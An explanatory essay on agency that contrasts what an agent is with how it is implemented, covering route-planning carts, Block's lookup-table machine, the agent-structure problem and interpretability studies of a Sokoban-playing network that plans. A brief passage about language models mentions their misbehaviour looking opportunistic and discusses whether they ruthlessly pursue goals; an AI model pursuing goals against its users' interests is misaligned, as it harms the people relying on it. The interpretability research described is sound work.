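# The nature of agency and its implementation: levels of description for artificial agents

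## What the two questions about agency ask

Agency is the capacity to act in pursuit of goals. Philosophers, biologists, economists and computer scientists apply the word mostly to people, but also to animals, companies, robots and programs. They disagree about what, if anything, agency requires beyond goal-directed behaviour. Much of the disagreement is about whether it matters how a system produces its behaviour, or what the system is made of, if the behaviour is right.

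The nature question is what it is for something to be an agent, and the implementation question is which parts and processes make a particular system behave as an agent, or be one. A biologist who traces the nerves that steer a crab towards food is working on the implementation question, and may never need to decide whether the crab acts or whether things merely happen in it.

Two route planners can find the shortest way across a city by different methods. The first starts at the driver's position and works outward junction by junction, always extending the shortest path it has, until it reaches the destination. The second starts at the destination, labels every junction with the remaining distance, and then reads off the route by following the decreasing distances. If they break ties the same way, they print the same directions on the same map. If each planner steered a self-driving delivery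 cart, someone watching from the pavement could not tell the carts apart.

The implementation question has a different answer for each cart, but it is less clear whether the nature question does. The answer seems at first to be the same for both, because if one cart is trying to reach the address, so is the other. However, the destination affects how the second planner treats every junction on the map, while the first planner uses it only to determine where to stop. Someone who thinks that having a goal requires an inner representation of it that steers behaviour throughout might credit the second cart with a goal and doubt that the first has one.

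### Acting for a reason, and simpler ways of acting

Philosophers have mostly begun their accounts of agency with human intentional action. The entry *Agency* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the standard conception to Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) and Donald Davidson (1963). According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Agency*, Anscombe's main work on action never uses the word "agency", and Davidson used it to mean intentional action.

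Suppose someone turns on a light, which alerts a burglar. Anscombe and Davidson count this as one event, intentional under the description "turning on the light" and unintentional under the description "alerting the burglar". Alerting the burglar is still something the person did, because the event is intentional under at least one description. To act intentionally is to act for a reason, which consists of a goal (to see the room) and a belief about how to reach it (that the switch works the light).

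Davidson argued that the desire and belief that form the reason for an action cause it as well as make sense of it. On the causal theory that grew out of this, an agent is a being functionally organised so that its desires, beliefs and intentions would cause the right movements in the right way.

The last four words matter a good deal, as an example of Davidson's shows. A climber is holding up his partner by a rope and forms the intention to let go, because the load is heavy and puts his own life at risk. The intention unnerves him so badly that his hand slackens. The intention caused exactly the movement he intended, yet the slackening happened to him and was not an act of letting go. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, and the encyclopedia's entry ranks it as the most serious problem for the theory. The example bears on the two questions because a fact about the process between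 motive and movement settles whether there was an action at all. The causal theorist's answer to the nature question therefore already includes inner workings, but not material, since chips would do as well as neurons if they stood in the same causal relations.

Some philosophers think this approach is mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of theories of action lists several, including Anscombe, who argue that action cannot be explained in terms of simpler components. Others, following Kant, want to study action from the agent's own perspective rather than through mechanistic explanation. If they are right, complete knowledge of the carts' wiring or the climber's nerves would not help answer the nature question.

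A more common complaint is that the standard account requires too much for agency. Pacherie (2026) observes in *Agency* that theorists who start from intentional action find it difficult to give a positive account of more elementary kinds. Simple organisms seem to do things without having beliefs. People sometimes act in a similar way. An improvising jazz musician hardly derives each note from a desire and a belief. Defenders of the standard account reply that the musician's long-term intentions still constrain the playing, and that the theory can cover intentional agency alone and leave room for more basic kinds.

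In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) describe agency as a profile of seven capacities rather than giving it a single definition. Each capacity comes in degrees: representing the environment and one's own options, having goals, attaching expected value to possible behaviours, choosing among them, planning and monitoring over time, learning from the gap between expectation and outcome, and doing all this without outside control. A sponge larva scores low. It has only a precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a spot on the reef to settle. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room and checks the floor for dust also scores low. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either has some agency, and they contrast both with a grain of sand in a current, even if the sand traces a similar path. On their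 account, an agent must be organised to use input and internal resources to get something done, so matching an agent's movement for a few minutes is not enough.

AI researchers usually require less of an agent, as *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) acknowledges. Its definition of "functional agency" builds on work by Kenton and colleagues. Roughly, an agent is a system that would change its policy (its rule for what to do in each situation) if it were aware that its decisions affected the world differently. Both delivery carts plausibly meet this definition, regardless of how their internal planners differ, because either will take another road if told that the bridge no longer leads across the river.

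### Function, program and machine

Computer scientists have a tidy vocabulary for what the two carts share and where they differ. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Artificial Intelligence*, the standard textbook, describe a rational agent as one that does the right thing, and the right action, to a first approximation, as the one that will make the agent most successful. The lecture page *Agents*, which follows the textbook's 2022 edition, sets out the further terms. An agent is anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. Its percept sequence is the complete history of what it has perceived. The agent function is the abstract mapping from every possible percept sequence to an action:

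*f* : *P*\* → *A*

where *P*\* is the set of all finite sequences of percepts and *A* the set of available actions. The agent program is a concrete procedure that computes *f* while running on some physical machine.

The two carts have the same agent function but different agent programs. (Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from reward, call the function a policy.) Engineers can use this distinction to identify what to keep fixed while rewriting the code. It does not settle the nature question, because the definition of "agent" used here is so broad that even a motion-sensitive light switch has an agent function. Something can have an agent function whether or not it is an agent in a more demanding sense.

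The neuroscientist David Marr drew a similar distinction in his book *Vision* (1982), which set out three levels for understanding any information-processing system. The computational level covers what the system computes and why that is the appropriate thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers the representations it uses and the steps it takes from input to output. The hardware level is the physical realisation of those steps. For the carts, the computational level is finding the shortest route to the destination. The algorithmic level is the outward search in one cart and the falling numbers in the other. It would also explain a difference in speed, because if a push knocks a cart off course, the second planner already has a number for the new junction, while the first must search again. The hardware might be a phone's processor or a room full of relays.

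Each of these levels describes the whole system in a certain vocabulary and at a certain fineness of detail. A cart's algorithm and its shortest-route computation are therefore two descriptions of the same cart, not separable parts of it. Marr reserved the word "implementation" for the hardware, while in the textbook's usage a program already implements a function. The implementation question covers both steps, from function to program and from program to hardware.

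### What stops a rock from being a computer

Many programs can implement one function and many machines can run one program, so we need a definition of implementation. An obvious definition is that a physical system implements a computation when its physical states map onto the computation's formal states and follow one another as the formal states should. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in a 1988 appendix that, under this definition, practically every physical system implements practically every computation.

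Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, goes through the argument in detail. Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07, and a finite-state automaton (an abstract machine with a limited number of states) that merely alternates between state A and state B. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation from outside keeps altering it. Its seven minutes therefore divide into seven distinct groups of physical states, *s*₁ to *s*₇. Now define

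*a* = *s*₁ or *s*₃ or *s*₅ or *s*₇  
*b* = *s*₂ or *s*₄ or *s*₆

and map *a* to A and *b* to B. The rock goes through *abababa*, which is ABABABA, so it has run the automaton. The recipe works for any other automaton without inputs, and for any other object that does not repeat its states. John Searle argued for a similar conclusion in 1990, in less detail. If running the right computation were enough for having a mind, or for being an agent, rocks would qualify.

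Chalmers replies that the mapping must cover what *would* have happened as well as what did. If the system were in state *a*, however it got there, it would have to move to *b*. The rock fails this test for two reasons. In a slightly different environment, it might have gone from *a* to some quite different state. And if the automaton's specification also contains a rule that C leads to D, nothing in the rock corresponds to that rule, because Putnam mapped only one run and C never came up in it.

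The reply needs repairs, which Chalmers makes himself. Give the rock a reliable clock, plus a dial that stays wherever someone sets it, and it does implement every automaton that takes no input. He accepts the result and blames the automata: a device without input can only run along fixed tracks, like a wind-up toy. With inputs the demand becomes much stiffer. For *every* rule of the form

(input *I*, state *S*) → (new state *S′*, output *O*)

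the physical system must be such that, in a state corresponding to *S* and with an input corresponding to *I*, it would go into a state corresponding to *S′* and produce an output corresponding to *O*.

The definition just given is still too permissive. Chalmers compares a machine that outputs zero whatever number it receives with one that works out whether the number is prime and then outputs zero either way. If the first machine also has a dial and a record of its past inputs, it implements the second under this definition. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive and moves to automata whose states have parts. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the rules must hold among the parts. Very few physical systems have the causal structure to implement a complex automaton of this kind.

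Not everyone accepts the appeal to what would have happened. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002) is a rejoinder to Chalmers, and Tim Maudlin had already raised a puzzle in 1989. Suppose someone blocks a connection in a part of the system that is currently idle. This changes what the system would have done in other circumstances, but could that alone end a conscious experience? The puzzle is hard for theories of consciousness. It is less of a problem for agency, because agency is a capacity, and capacities depend on what would happen in other circumstances. A cart whose steering would jam at every junction except the ones on today's route still arrives, but it was not capable of heading for the address in the way the other carts are.

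### Many ways to realise one thing

Facts of one kind *supervene* on facts of another when two cases can't differ in the first kind without also differing in the second. If agency supervenes on the physical facts, then two carts that match atom for atom, including in their surroundings and histories, are either both agents or both not. Two carts with very different atoms could still both be agents or both not be. Philosophers with quite different views accept supervenience, so it can't settle their disagreements.

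*Multiple realisability* is the claim that such agreement across differences is possible. In the general form given by *Mind and Multiple Realizability* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, instances of two or more distinct types can realise instances of a single type. Philosophical discussion of the idea began with pain. According to the entry *Multiple Realizability* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Putnam pointed out in 1967 that mammals, birds and octopuses all seem capable of pain although their nervous systems differ greatly, which makes it unlikely that pain is identical with one kind of brain state. Ned Block and Jerry Fodor added that ordinary functional things such as mousetraps are also multiply realisable. These examples motivate functionalism, which *Functionalism, reductionism, and levels of reality* summarises as "to be x is to play the role of x."

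Zenon Pylyshyn's example from 1984 comes closer to agency. A pedestrian in the United States sees a car crash, runs to a telephone and dials 9, then 1. Anyone who knows what the pedestrian saw, knows and intends can predict that the next digit will almost certainly be another 1. A physiologist who followed this one sequence of nerve firings and muscle contractions would miss the generalisation, because indefinitely many other sequences could have amounted to the same learning, noticing and dialling.

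Critics have attacked the inference more than the examples. Temperature is one thing in a gas and another in a solid or a plasma, yet physicists count its reduction to the motion of particles as a textbook success, carried out separately for each state of matter. Psychology may likewise reduce species by species. If agency were like that, the sensible question would be what agency is *in animals* or *in programs*, and the general question about its nature would have an answer with little content. Other critics dispute the examples. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports arguments from neuroscience that many supposed cases of multiple realisation turn out, on closer examination, not to be cases of it. That objection doesn't apply to the delivery carts, since programmers do compute one function in several ways. But the carts show only that a *function* is multiply realised, and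 concluding that agency is too requires a further premise.

### Three views, and a fourth claim that resembles one of them

On the *separability view*, one can state what agency is without saying how it is implemented, and many different implementations can suffice. List (2025) is a clear recent example, in *Can AI systems have free will?* He treats intentional agency, the first of his three conditions for free will, as a high-level property that hardware implements in both brains and computers. He argues that a low-level description does not make the high-level one false, and he thinks the high-level description often picks out the better cause. When someone raises an arm to vote in a committee, for example, the arm would have stayed down without the intention to vote, and with that intention it would have gone up in other similar circumstances too. The exact microstate of the brain, by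 contrast, is too fine-grained to vary systematically with the vote.

According to the *dependence view*, agency consists partly in facts about a system's inner workings, material or history. Proponents disagree about which facts. Realists about mental representation require an agent to have internal states with the right contents, however it behaves. Barandiaran and colleagues (2009) require an agent to maintain itself by metabolism, so they deny even minimal agency to the artificial systems of their day.

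A view can limit which systems *can* be agents without being a dependence view. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) defends such a limit for the kind of agency at work in human decision-making. Even if its argument succeeds, material does not become part of the definition of an agent. The paper defines an agent in terms of utility, without mentioning material, and physics then excludes certain candidates. Similarly, the fact that nobody can build a mousetrap out of steam does not make solidity part of the definition of a mousetrap.

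It also helps to ask what a separability claim separates agency from. Davidson's theory separates it from neurons but ties it to a pattern of inner causes, so it is a separability view about material and a dependence view about inner workings. List's position is similar in one respect. His agents have belief-like and goal-like states, and he thinks whether a given AI system has them is largely an empirical question.

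Holders of the *continuum view* doubt that there is a line between "nature" and "implementation". They take the terms to be relative, since each level implements the one above and is implemented by the one below. The view comes mainly from William Lycan. Johnson (2009), in *An Account of the Relationship between Psychological Capacities and Neurobiological Activities*, reports his position that "function" and "structure" are labels relative to a place in a hierarchy. In the carts, outward search implements finding the shortest route, comparisons of stored numbers implement the search, and transistors implement the comparisons. Finding the route, in turn, helps to implement delivering a parcel. The view is compatible with some forms of dependence. According to Johnson, Lycan himself understands psychological functions as purposes that natural selection established, which makes history part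 of their nature. The relativity of the labels also does not imply that agency occurs at every level.

The continuum view is distinct from the claim that *whether something is an agent depends on how one describes it*, though people sometimes confuse the two. The continuum view is about how descriptions of one system relate to each other, and all of those descriptions can be true together. On the other claim, whether a system counts as an agent can change when an observer attends to different features, even if the system itself stays the same. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders make a claim of this sort when they write, in a passage List quotes, that agenthood depends on a level of analysis. Some readers also find one in Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational holder of beliefs and desires. List accepts many levels of description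 but rejects this claim. He treats the usefulness of describing a system in terms of goals as evidence of a real capacity, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but is not what the ability consists in.

### Changing what lies beneath

We can test all of these positions by keeping a system fixed at one level of description, changing something at the level below, and seeing whether the judgment about its agency changes. With the carts, we can keep the agent function fixed and swap the planner, then keep the planner fixed and swap the processor. If the dispute is over *which* thing is the agent, we can leave the machinery unchanged and move the agent's boundary from the planner to the whole cart, or to the cart together with its dispatcher.

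The test is easy to rig. If "fixed behaviour" covers only what happened on one afternoon, the cart with the jamming steering counts as equal to the others, so the fixed behaviour must also include what the system would do on other routes. And if the verdict comes from a definition that mentions only the fixed level, no change below that level can alter it, so there must be an independent reason to call the altered system an agent or to refuse.

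If the verdict stays the same through every change beneath a level, that supports separability from that level downwards. If a change alters the verdict, the changed fact may be one that agency requires on the dependence view, and the next step is to hold that fact fixed and vary the facts beneath it. Suppose a critic decides that the second cart pursues its address and the first does not, because of the numbers on the junctions. Those numbers could be charges in a chip or chalk marks on a paper map. If the verdict is the same in both cases, the critic has found an inner fact that matters and has many implementations, as a holder of the continuum view would expect. If the verdict holds only when the numbers are charges, agency depends on the material.

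## A lookup table that acts like an agent

The most drastic way to change an agent's implementation without changing its agent function is to replace the program with a table of its outputs. Suppose a delivery cart receives one of ten signals at each junction. Nine give the direction of the address, and the tenth means that the road ahead is closed. A short program can steer the cart by taking the road nearest to the last direction received, and trying the next nearest if that road is closed. The program could be replaced with a table that has a row for every sequence of signals the cart could have received so far, and each row would list the turn the program would have made. A cart using the table would have the same agent function, but it would choose every turn by looking up a row.

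For a trip of up to 20 junctions, the table needs a row for every sequence of between 1 and 20 signals:

10 + 10² + … + 10²⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁰

At one byte per row, the table would fill about 111 million one-terabyte drives, and each further junction makes it ten times larger. The program fits on a page regardless of the length of the trip.

### Block's machine

Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), used a table of this kind to argue against the idea that intelligence is a matter of behaviour alone. By intelligence he meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. He started from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The test is a poor definition of intelligence, because judges can be gullible and an intelligent machine might pretend to be stupid. Block therefore gave his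 opponents a better definition, that being intelligent means having the *capacity* to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might say. Someone who is paralysed or uncooperative still has that capacity.

Block then described a machine that can hold a sensible conversation by looking up its replies. Its programmers list every conversation that people could type within an hour and in which at least one side makes sense throughout. The list is finite, since a typist can produce only so many strings of letters in an hour. To keep the replies in character, the programmers might answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the interrogator answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C and chooses its next reply the same way. Block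 thinks anyone who knows how this works will agree that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". He calls his conclusion *psychologism*, the view that two systems could be alike in everything they do and would do, and still differ in intelligence because of how they process information.

Block claims very little about which kinds of processing are good enough for intelligence. If Martians traded with us and made films we enjoyed, and their psychology turned out to work on quite different engineering principles, he thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. Psychologism holds that intelligence depends on how behaviour is produced. It rules out at least one way of producing the behaviour but leaves open how many others would do, which allows for plenty of multiple realisability.

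The argument applies to movement as well as conversation. An intelligent creature could have eyes that deliver pictures made of a fixed number of black and white dots. In a finite time it could receive only finitely many sequences of such pictures, so programmers could in principle list them all and store a movement for each. The resulting robot would behave in every situation as a person would, with every movement taken from a table.

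According to the causal theory of action, this robot does not act, because no desire or belief causes its movements. Block later pointed out that the same series of motions might be throwing or a dance to get rid of ants, depending on its mental cause, and on this theory the robot does neither. The ants example alone would not establish psychologism, because the thrower and the dancer would behave differently once the ants had gone, whereas the table robot and the person would still behave alike. The robot also does badly on Chai and Railton's profile of capacities, because it neither values nor compares its options. It does better on the functional definition of agency that the two route planners met, because the cart with the table will take another road if it receives a message that a bridge is closed, provided the table has a row for that message.

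### Could the table be disqualified in some other way?

One objection to Block's machine is that nobody could build it. Block estimates, on assumptions he admits are arbitrary, that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation takes about 100 of them. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that a definition of intelligence is a claim about a concept, so a counterexample only has to be logically possible. He also thinks engineers could make the table much smaller. A branching tree would avoid storing the same openings repeatedly, and a machine that only had to match an ordinary, bored, distracted person could cover many gaps with stock phrases.

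Physical impossibility matters more when we ask what to infer from behaviour. A cart that copes with long and varied trips is almost certainly computing something, because the table would be too big to build. *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious* similarly argues that even a civilisation with the energy of a whole galaxy could not build a true table of the required size, and that anything it did build to do the job would have to be conscious. The first claim is easier to accept than the second, because ruling out a table doesn't show what is there instead.

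Daniel Dennett suggested defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly *by a method that averts exponential explosion*, the kind of growth that makes the cart's table ten times larger at each junction. This excludes the table, but as Block says, it does so by placing a condition on inner processing, which concedes his point. Block also doubts the condition itself. A compact enough table might meet it if postponing the explosion for long enough is sufficient, and humans might not meet it if the explosion has to be avoided altogether, because nobody has shown that human brains avoid it.

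Another reply, which Block accepts, is that the intelligence belongs to whoever compiled the table. If the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He compares the machine to a man who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once but is only passing each one's moves to the other. He doesn't think that every machine's intelligence belongs to its builders, because a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems could produce answers of its own, much as a child has thoughts that are not its parents'.

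Block considers the table unintelligent because its processing is so elementary. He says in a footnote that a table that came into being by cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent, although there would be no programmers to credit. Some philosophers do make history part of what agency is, and on their view the table's origin might disqualify it as an agent.

The table also covers only twenty junctions. At the twenty-first, the cart that uses it has no row to look up, so if the trip continues, the two carts no longer have the same agent function. Block answers that people have limits too, since nobody could keep up a conversation for five hundred years. A critic could reply that a person would carry on, given enough life and memory, and the table would not. Block accepts this, but says that stating it properly requires distinguishing a person's language mechanisms from memory, motivation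 and fatigue, which again means describing inner workings.

The limit on range is a serious practical worry with real systems. *Behavior versus structure*, an explanatory page on agent foundations research, notes that agent-like behaviour on some inputs need not carry over to others, whereas agent-like structure implies that it will. Engineers who had tested the cart only on ten-junction trips would not know whether the later rows contained nonsense. This is a good reason to look inside a system before trusting it, but it leaves open whether a table with every row correct would be an agent.

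Hanoch Ben-Yami accepts that Block's machine lacks intelligence but disputes the reason. In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), he argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour shows that it is unintelligent, and that its inner processes are irrelevant. He compares the machine to a suitor reciting romantic poetry that someone else whispers to him. The comparison seems to depend on treating the source of the words as part of the behaviour. If that is allowed, his disagreement with Block is more about what to call "behaviour" than about the machine.

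### Does agent-like behaviour imply agent-like architecture?

Even if a lookup table could never be an agent, agent-like behaviour might still be good evidence that a system is one. In 2019 the AI safety researcher Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. This question became known on the forum LessWrong as the agent-structure problem. The forum's page *Agent-Structure Problem* defines it as whether systems that behave like agents must have an internal structure that makes them agentic, usually one involving some kind of search.

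Garrabrant admitted that his question was not well specified. He suggested that "agent-like architecture" could mean, for example, a model of the world, a goal, and a search for an output that the model predicts will lead to the goal. Defining agent-like behaviour as whatever only such an architecture can produce would make the answer trivially yes.

Garrabrant thought that a giant lookup table was not a direct counterexample to the conjecture, because the only way to get such a table might be to use an agent-like architecture to search for it. The cart's table, for example, came from running the short program on every sequence of signals. A program that printed all possible tables wouldn't avoid the search, because someone would still have to pick out the good one. He therefore widened the conjecture so that the architecture must be in the program, in its causal history, or in the process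 that brought the program to your attention.

Garrabrant also saw a possible conflict with Rice's theorem, which shows that no general procedure can decide from any program's code whether what it computes has a given non-trivial property. He was looking for a class of architectures that could be identified equally well by code or by behaviour, which seems to go against the spirit of the theorem. He hoped that a probabilistic claim covering a program's whole history might survive. The claim would have to be probabilistic anyway, because a table like Block's could arise by accident, without a suitable history, although nobody should expect to come across one.

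Participants then discussed the digger wasp *Sphex*, which does the same thing whenever it meets the same stimulus. The wasp may not be an agent, or it may be part of an extended agent whose search took place over generations of ancestral wasps and whose world model was their surroundings. One participant replied that such broad meanings of "world model" and "search" more or less guarantee the conjecture. But the agent is then evolution, and its goal is survival, whatever the wasp seems to be pursuing. Garrabrant was willing to include evolution. If he is right, the conjecture lets us infer from the wasp's behaviour that there was something agent-like in its past, but not whether the wasp itself is an agent.

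### Attempts to state the problem precisely

The researcher John Wentworth set out a narrower version in 2022. Suppose a system robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small set of their possible states. The task is to prove that it very probably contains a world model and a search process, with the probability approaching 1 as the system becomes larger or more powerful. Both must be real subsystems. For instance, the search process may exchange information with the rest of the system only by receiving a problem and returning a plan. Wentworth does not accept a proof that the system behaves *as if* it had these parts.

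One commenter described an agent that would be a problem for this version. It starts with some plan, then repeatedly samples possible models of the world and adjusts the plan based on them. It never stores one overall model, and it would be hard to say which part of the code was modelling and which was planning. The commenter argued that it would still arrive at the same plan as an agent that separates the two, though generally with more computation. If so, a proof would have to rely on efficiency, for example by showing that the planning method that needs the least computation keeps modelling and planning separate.

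Alex Altair, who led a small team on the problem in 2024, put efficiency into the set-up. Take a large class of policies and run each one in a wide range of environments for a time *t*. (The range must be wide because a simple rule can succeed in a narrow one: following the left-hand wall gets you out of any maze without loops.) Keep only the policies whose performance falls short of the ideal by at most *δ* and whose description is no longer than *n*. The limit on length removes lookup tables, since their descriptions grow exponentially with time. Altair hoped to show that every remaining policy *π* satisfies

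struct(*π*) ≥ 1 − *ε*(*t*, *δ*, *n*)

where struct measures how agent-like a policy's structure is, from 0 to 1, and *ε* shrinks towards zero as the runs get longer and the shortfall gets smaller.

Nobody has proved Altair's inequality, and Altair said it was not yet even a conjecture because he had not defined most of its terms, including struct. He allowed that some policies might perform perfectly with no agent structure. The theorem that general agents contain world models does not establish agent structure either, because its proof recovers the model from the policy alone, and a lookup table can have the same policy. Even a proof of the inequality would cover only short programs. It would give a reason to expect agent structure in capable systems of limited size, but it would not settle whether the table is an agent.

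### Language models as tables of circuits

*LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, tries to explain why large language models don't seem to its author to pursue goals ruthlessly. In 2019, the author would have expected AI systems as capable as those of early 2026 to do so. According to the post, a language model, which produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, is something like a huge table of *circuits*, small pieces of computation that each do one job in a few steps. The circuits overlap in the same neurons, so a network can hold far more of them than one would expect from its width. A quick parallel computation selects a circuit that suits the problem, and later circuits work on the output of earlier ones.

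The evidence is mostly informal. The author has the impression that models often try one strategy after another, and less often use the details of a failure to construct a new strategy. Their misbehaviour also looks opportunistic rather than part of a larger plan. The author concedes that long chains of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, allow much more serial computation and might make the whole account irrelevant.

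Several commenters accepted the description but rejected the author's conclusions. The post treats the single token passed on at each step, about ten bits of information, as a severe bottleneck. One commenter replied that humans also have narrow short-term memory and rely on shallow heuristics most of the time. Another pointed out that the model's attention mechanism lets later steps read internal states from earlier ones, which carry far more than ten bits. Others observed that simple parts can add up to something of a different kind, just as one can build any program out of logic gates, which are as shallow as circuits get.

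That last objection shows how different these "tables" are from Block's, which stores finished replies that somebody has already thought of. A stored circuit is a procedure, so it can work on inputs that nobody listed. Findings from inside a model fit stored circuits better than a table of replies. According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, researchers at the AI company Anthropic found that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku used similar circuits for the same prompt in three different languages. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues against the comparison more broadly, saying that AI companies saw it was inefficient to write in everything a model needed to know, as in a giant lookup table, and gave the models learning algorithms instead.

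*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) uses the same phrase for a claim about behaviour. It says that a model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contain sufficiently similar tasks. A model should therefore play chess far better than "chmess", a version of chess with altered rules, whereas a typical human would be only somewhat better at chess. The theory allows for success at unfamiliar tasks that break down into familiar ones, such as multiplying two numbers and then naming the capital of Bolivia. Experiments can test these predictions without examining the model's internals, so they could not show that it contains a table. A system that reasons but has practised only certain kinds of problem might have the same strengths and weaknesses.

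### Swapping the program for the table

Over 20 junctions, the two carts at the start of this section would respond in the same way to every possible sequence of signals. Someone who holds that agency is a matter of behaviour will therefore call both of them agents or neither. That position is consistent, and it need not involve crediting the table with intelligence. Someone who thinks that pursuing a goal involves working out which option leads to it will call at most the first cart an agent. Showing that the carts have the same agent function gives neither of them a reason to change their mind, so it settles the question of agency only for people who already hold that behaviour suffices.

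Copying the table from disk drives onto paper cards for a clerk to search would change hardly anyone's mind about whether the second cart is an agent. People who deny that it is one object to its reliance on a lookup table, whether a computer or a clerk searches it.

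## A Sokoban-playing network that learned to plan

The engineers who train a neural network know what they built and what they rewarded, but usually not how the trained network chooses its actions. It may be planning, or it may be closer to a lookup table, with a large stock of responses that happen to suit the problems it meets. Researchers have spent several years trying to find out which is true of one kind of network, which plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

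In Sokoban, the player walks around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so a box in a corner stays there, and if the corner isn't a target, the level can't be solved. A push that looks helpful can therefore ruin a level long before the mistake becomes obvious. The levels in these experiments usually have four boxes and four targets, so every box has to end up on a target.

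### A network without a planner

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network to play Sokoban by *model-free* reinforcement learning. The network received the board as input, chose a move and earned reward for putting boxes on targets. The training algorithm adjusted the network's weights to make rewarding moves more likely. The researchers gave the network no description of how moves change the board and no routine for trying out moves in advance.

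The network's designers gave it a memory shaped like the board. Each of its three layers keeps a set of numbers for every square and updates them based on that square and its neighbours, using the same weights for every square. Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times, then carries its memory over to the next move.

Many definitions of planning require explicit look-ahead with a model of the environment. Guez and colleagues wondered how such a definition would apply to a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. They took "a behaviourist approach" and looked for the expected effects of planning: coping with unfamiliar levels, learning from little data, and doing better with more time to compute.

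The network did well against rivals whose designers had built planning into their structure. After a billion training steps, the networks solved these shares of levels that they had not seen before:

| Network | What the designers built in | Levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| Guez and colleagues' network | Board-shaped memory, repeated computation | 99% |
| ResNet | Many layers, no memory | 96% |
| I2A | Simulation of possible futures | 84% |
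| Flat LSTM | Memory without the shape of the board | 74% |
| ATreeC | A search tree | 57% |
| VIN | Value iteration, a standard planning method | 56% |

The comparison is a little unfair to I2A, whose designers had reported 90% in a somewhat different set-up. Built-in planning also helped when it closely matched the problem. On a plain navigation task, VIN solved 80% of the levels after a million steps, while Guez and colleagues' network solved only 30%. After ten million steps, their network was slightly ahead.

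The network could also solve levels with seven boxes, though its success rate was 3.5 percentage points lower. When the researchers made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. The flat LSTM did not improve. A fixed set of reflexes would not benefit from extra time with an unchanged board, so reflexes, the simplest alternative to planning, are unlikely to explain this result. However, the result doesn't show what the network does during the extra steps.

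### Reading the plan and changing it

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network of the same design and examined its internals. They counted the network as planning if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and was influenced by them when it acted. This definition doesn't require a separate model of the world.

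To look for plans, the researchers asked whether the network would push a box off each square later in the level, and if so, in which direction. They asked a similar question about the player's own steps. The right answers are known only once the rest of the level has been played. The researchers then trained *linear probes*, very simple classifiers, to predict the answers from the network's activations. A probe multiplies the 32 numbers that a layer holds for one square by a set of weights and picks one of five answers (up, down, left, right or never). With only 160 weights, it has little capacity to work out a route itself. Probes given the board instead of the activations did much worse, so the network had computed something that such a simple classifier can't get directly from the board.

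When the researchers drew the answers on the board as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though sometimes an arrow was missing. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some levels a short route appeared, proved impossible, and was replaced by a longer one. This is the main evidence that the network evaluates its plans, but it's weaker than the other evidence because the researchers picked the examples.

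The network planned better when it had extra time. Bush and colleagues made it wait five steps before moving, which gave it fifteen more passes through its layers, and the arrows came to match its later moves more closely. During training, the network began to benefit from extra time at about the stage when the probes could decode its routes well.

A probe might read a plan that has no influence on what the network does. To test this, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, where the network normally takes the short one. They added the pattern their probe had learned for "never" to the activations on the squares of the short route. They also added the pattern for the direction that leads along the long route to the activations on its first square. They counted a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route.

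Altering the player's route in the last layer worked in 98.8% of cases, against 27.8% for random patterns of similar size. Altering a box's route there worked in 80.6% of cases, against 4.1%. In the first layer, altering a box's route worked in only 56.2% of cases, against 31.5% for random patterns. The researchers made the 200 test levels of each type by rotating and reflecting only 25 designs, and the results for random patterns varied widely between sets. Even so, the researchers had marked only the first square of the long route with a direction, and in the examples they show, the network filled in the rest.

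### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, had trained another network of this design and found that its plan predicted its moves about 50 steps ahead. The network often walked in circles at the start of a level, which gave it time to compute before it committed to a push. *Planning Behavior in a Recurrent Neural Network That Plays Sokoban* reports that the network circled less when the researchers gave it extra computation.

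*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) then analyzed the same network in much more detail. Each layer holds 32 numbers for every square, and a channel is one of these numbers tracked across the whole board. Most channels had a meaning the researchers could read. For example, one might be high wherever a box will move right, and another wherever a box will move down. Of the 96 channels in the three layers, 59 carried routes. Erasing what those 59 remembered from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. There were more route channels to erase, but erasing a random 37 of them still reduced the share by 41.3%.

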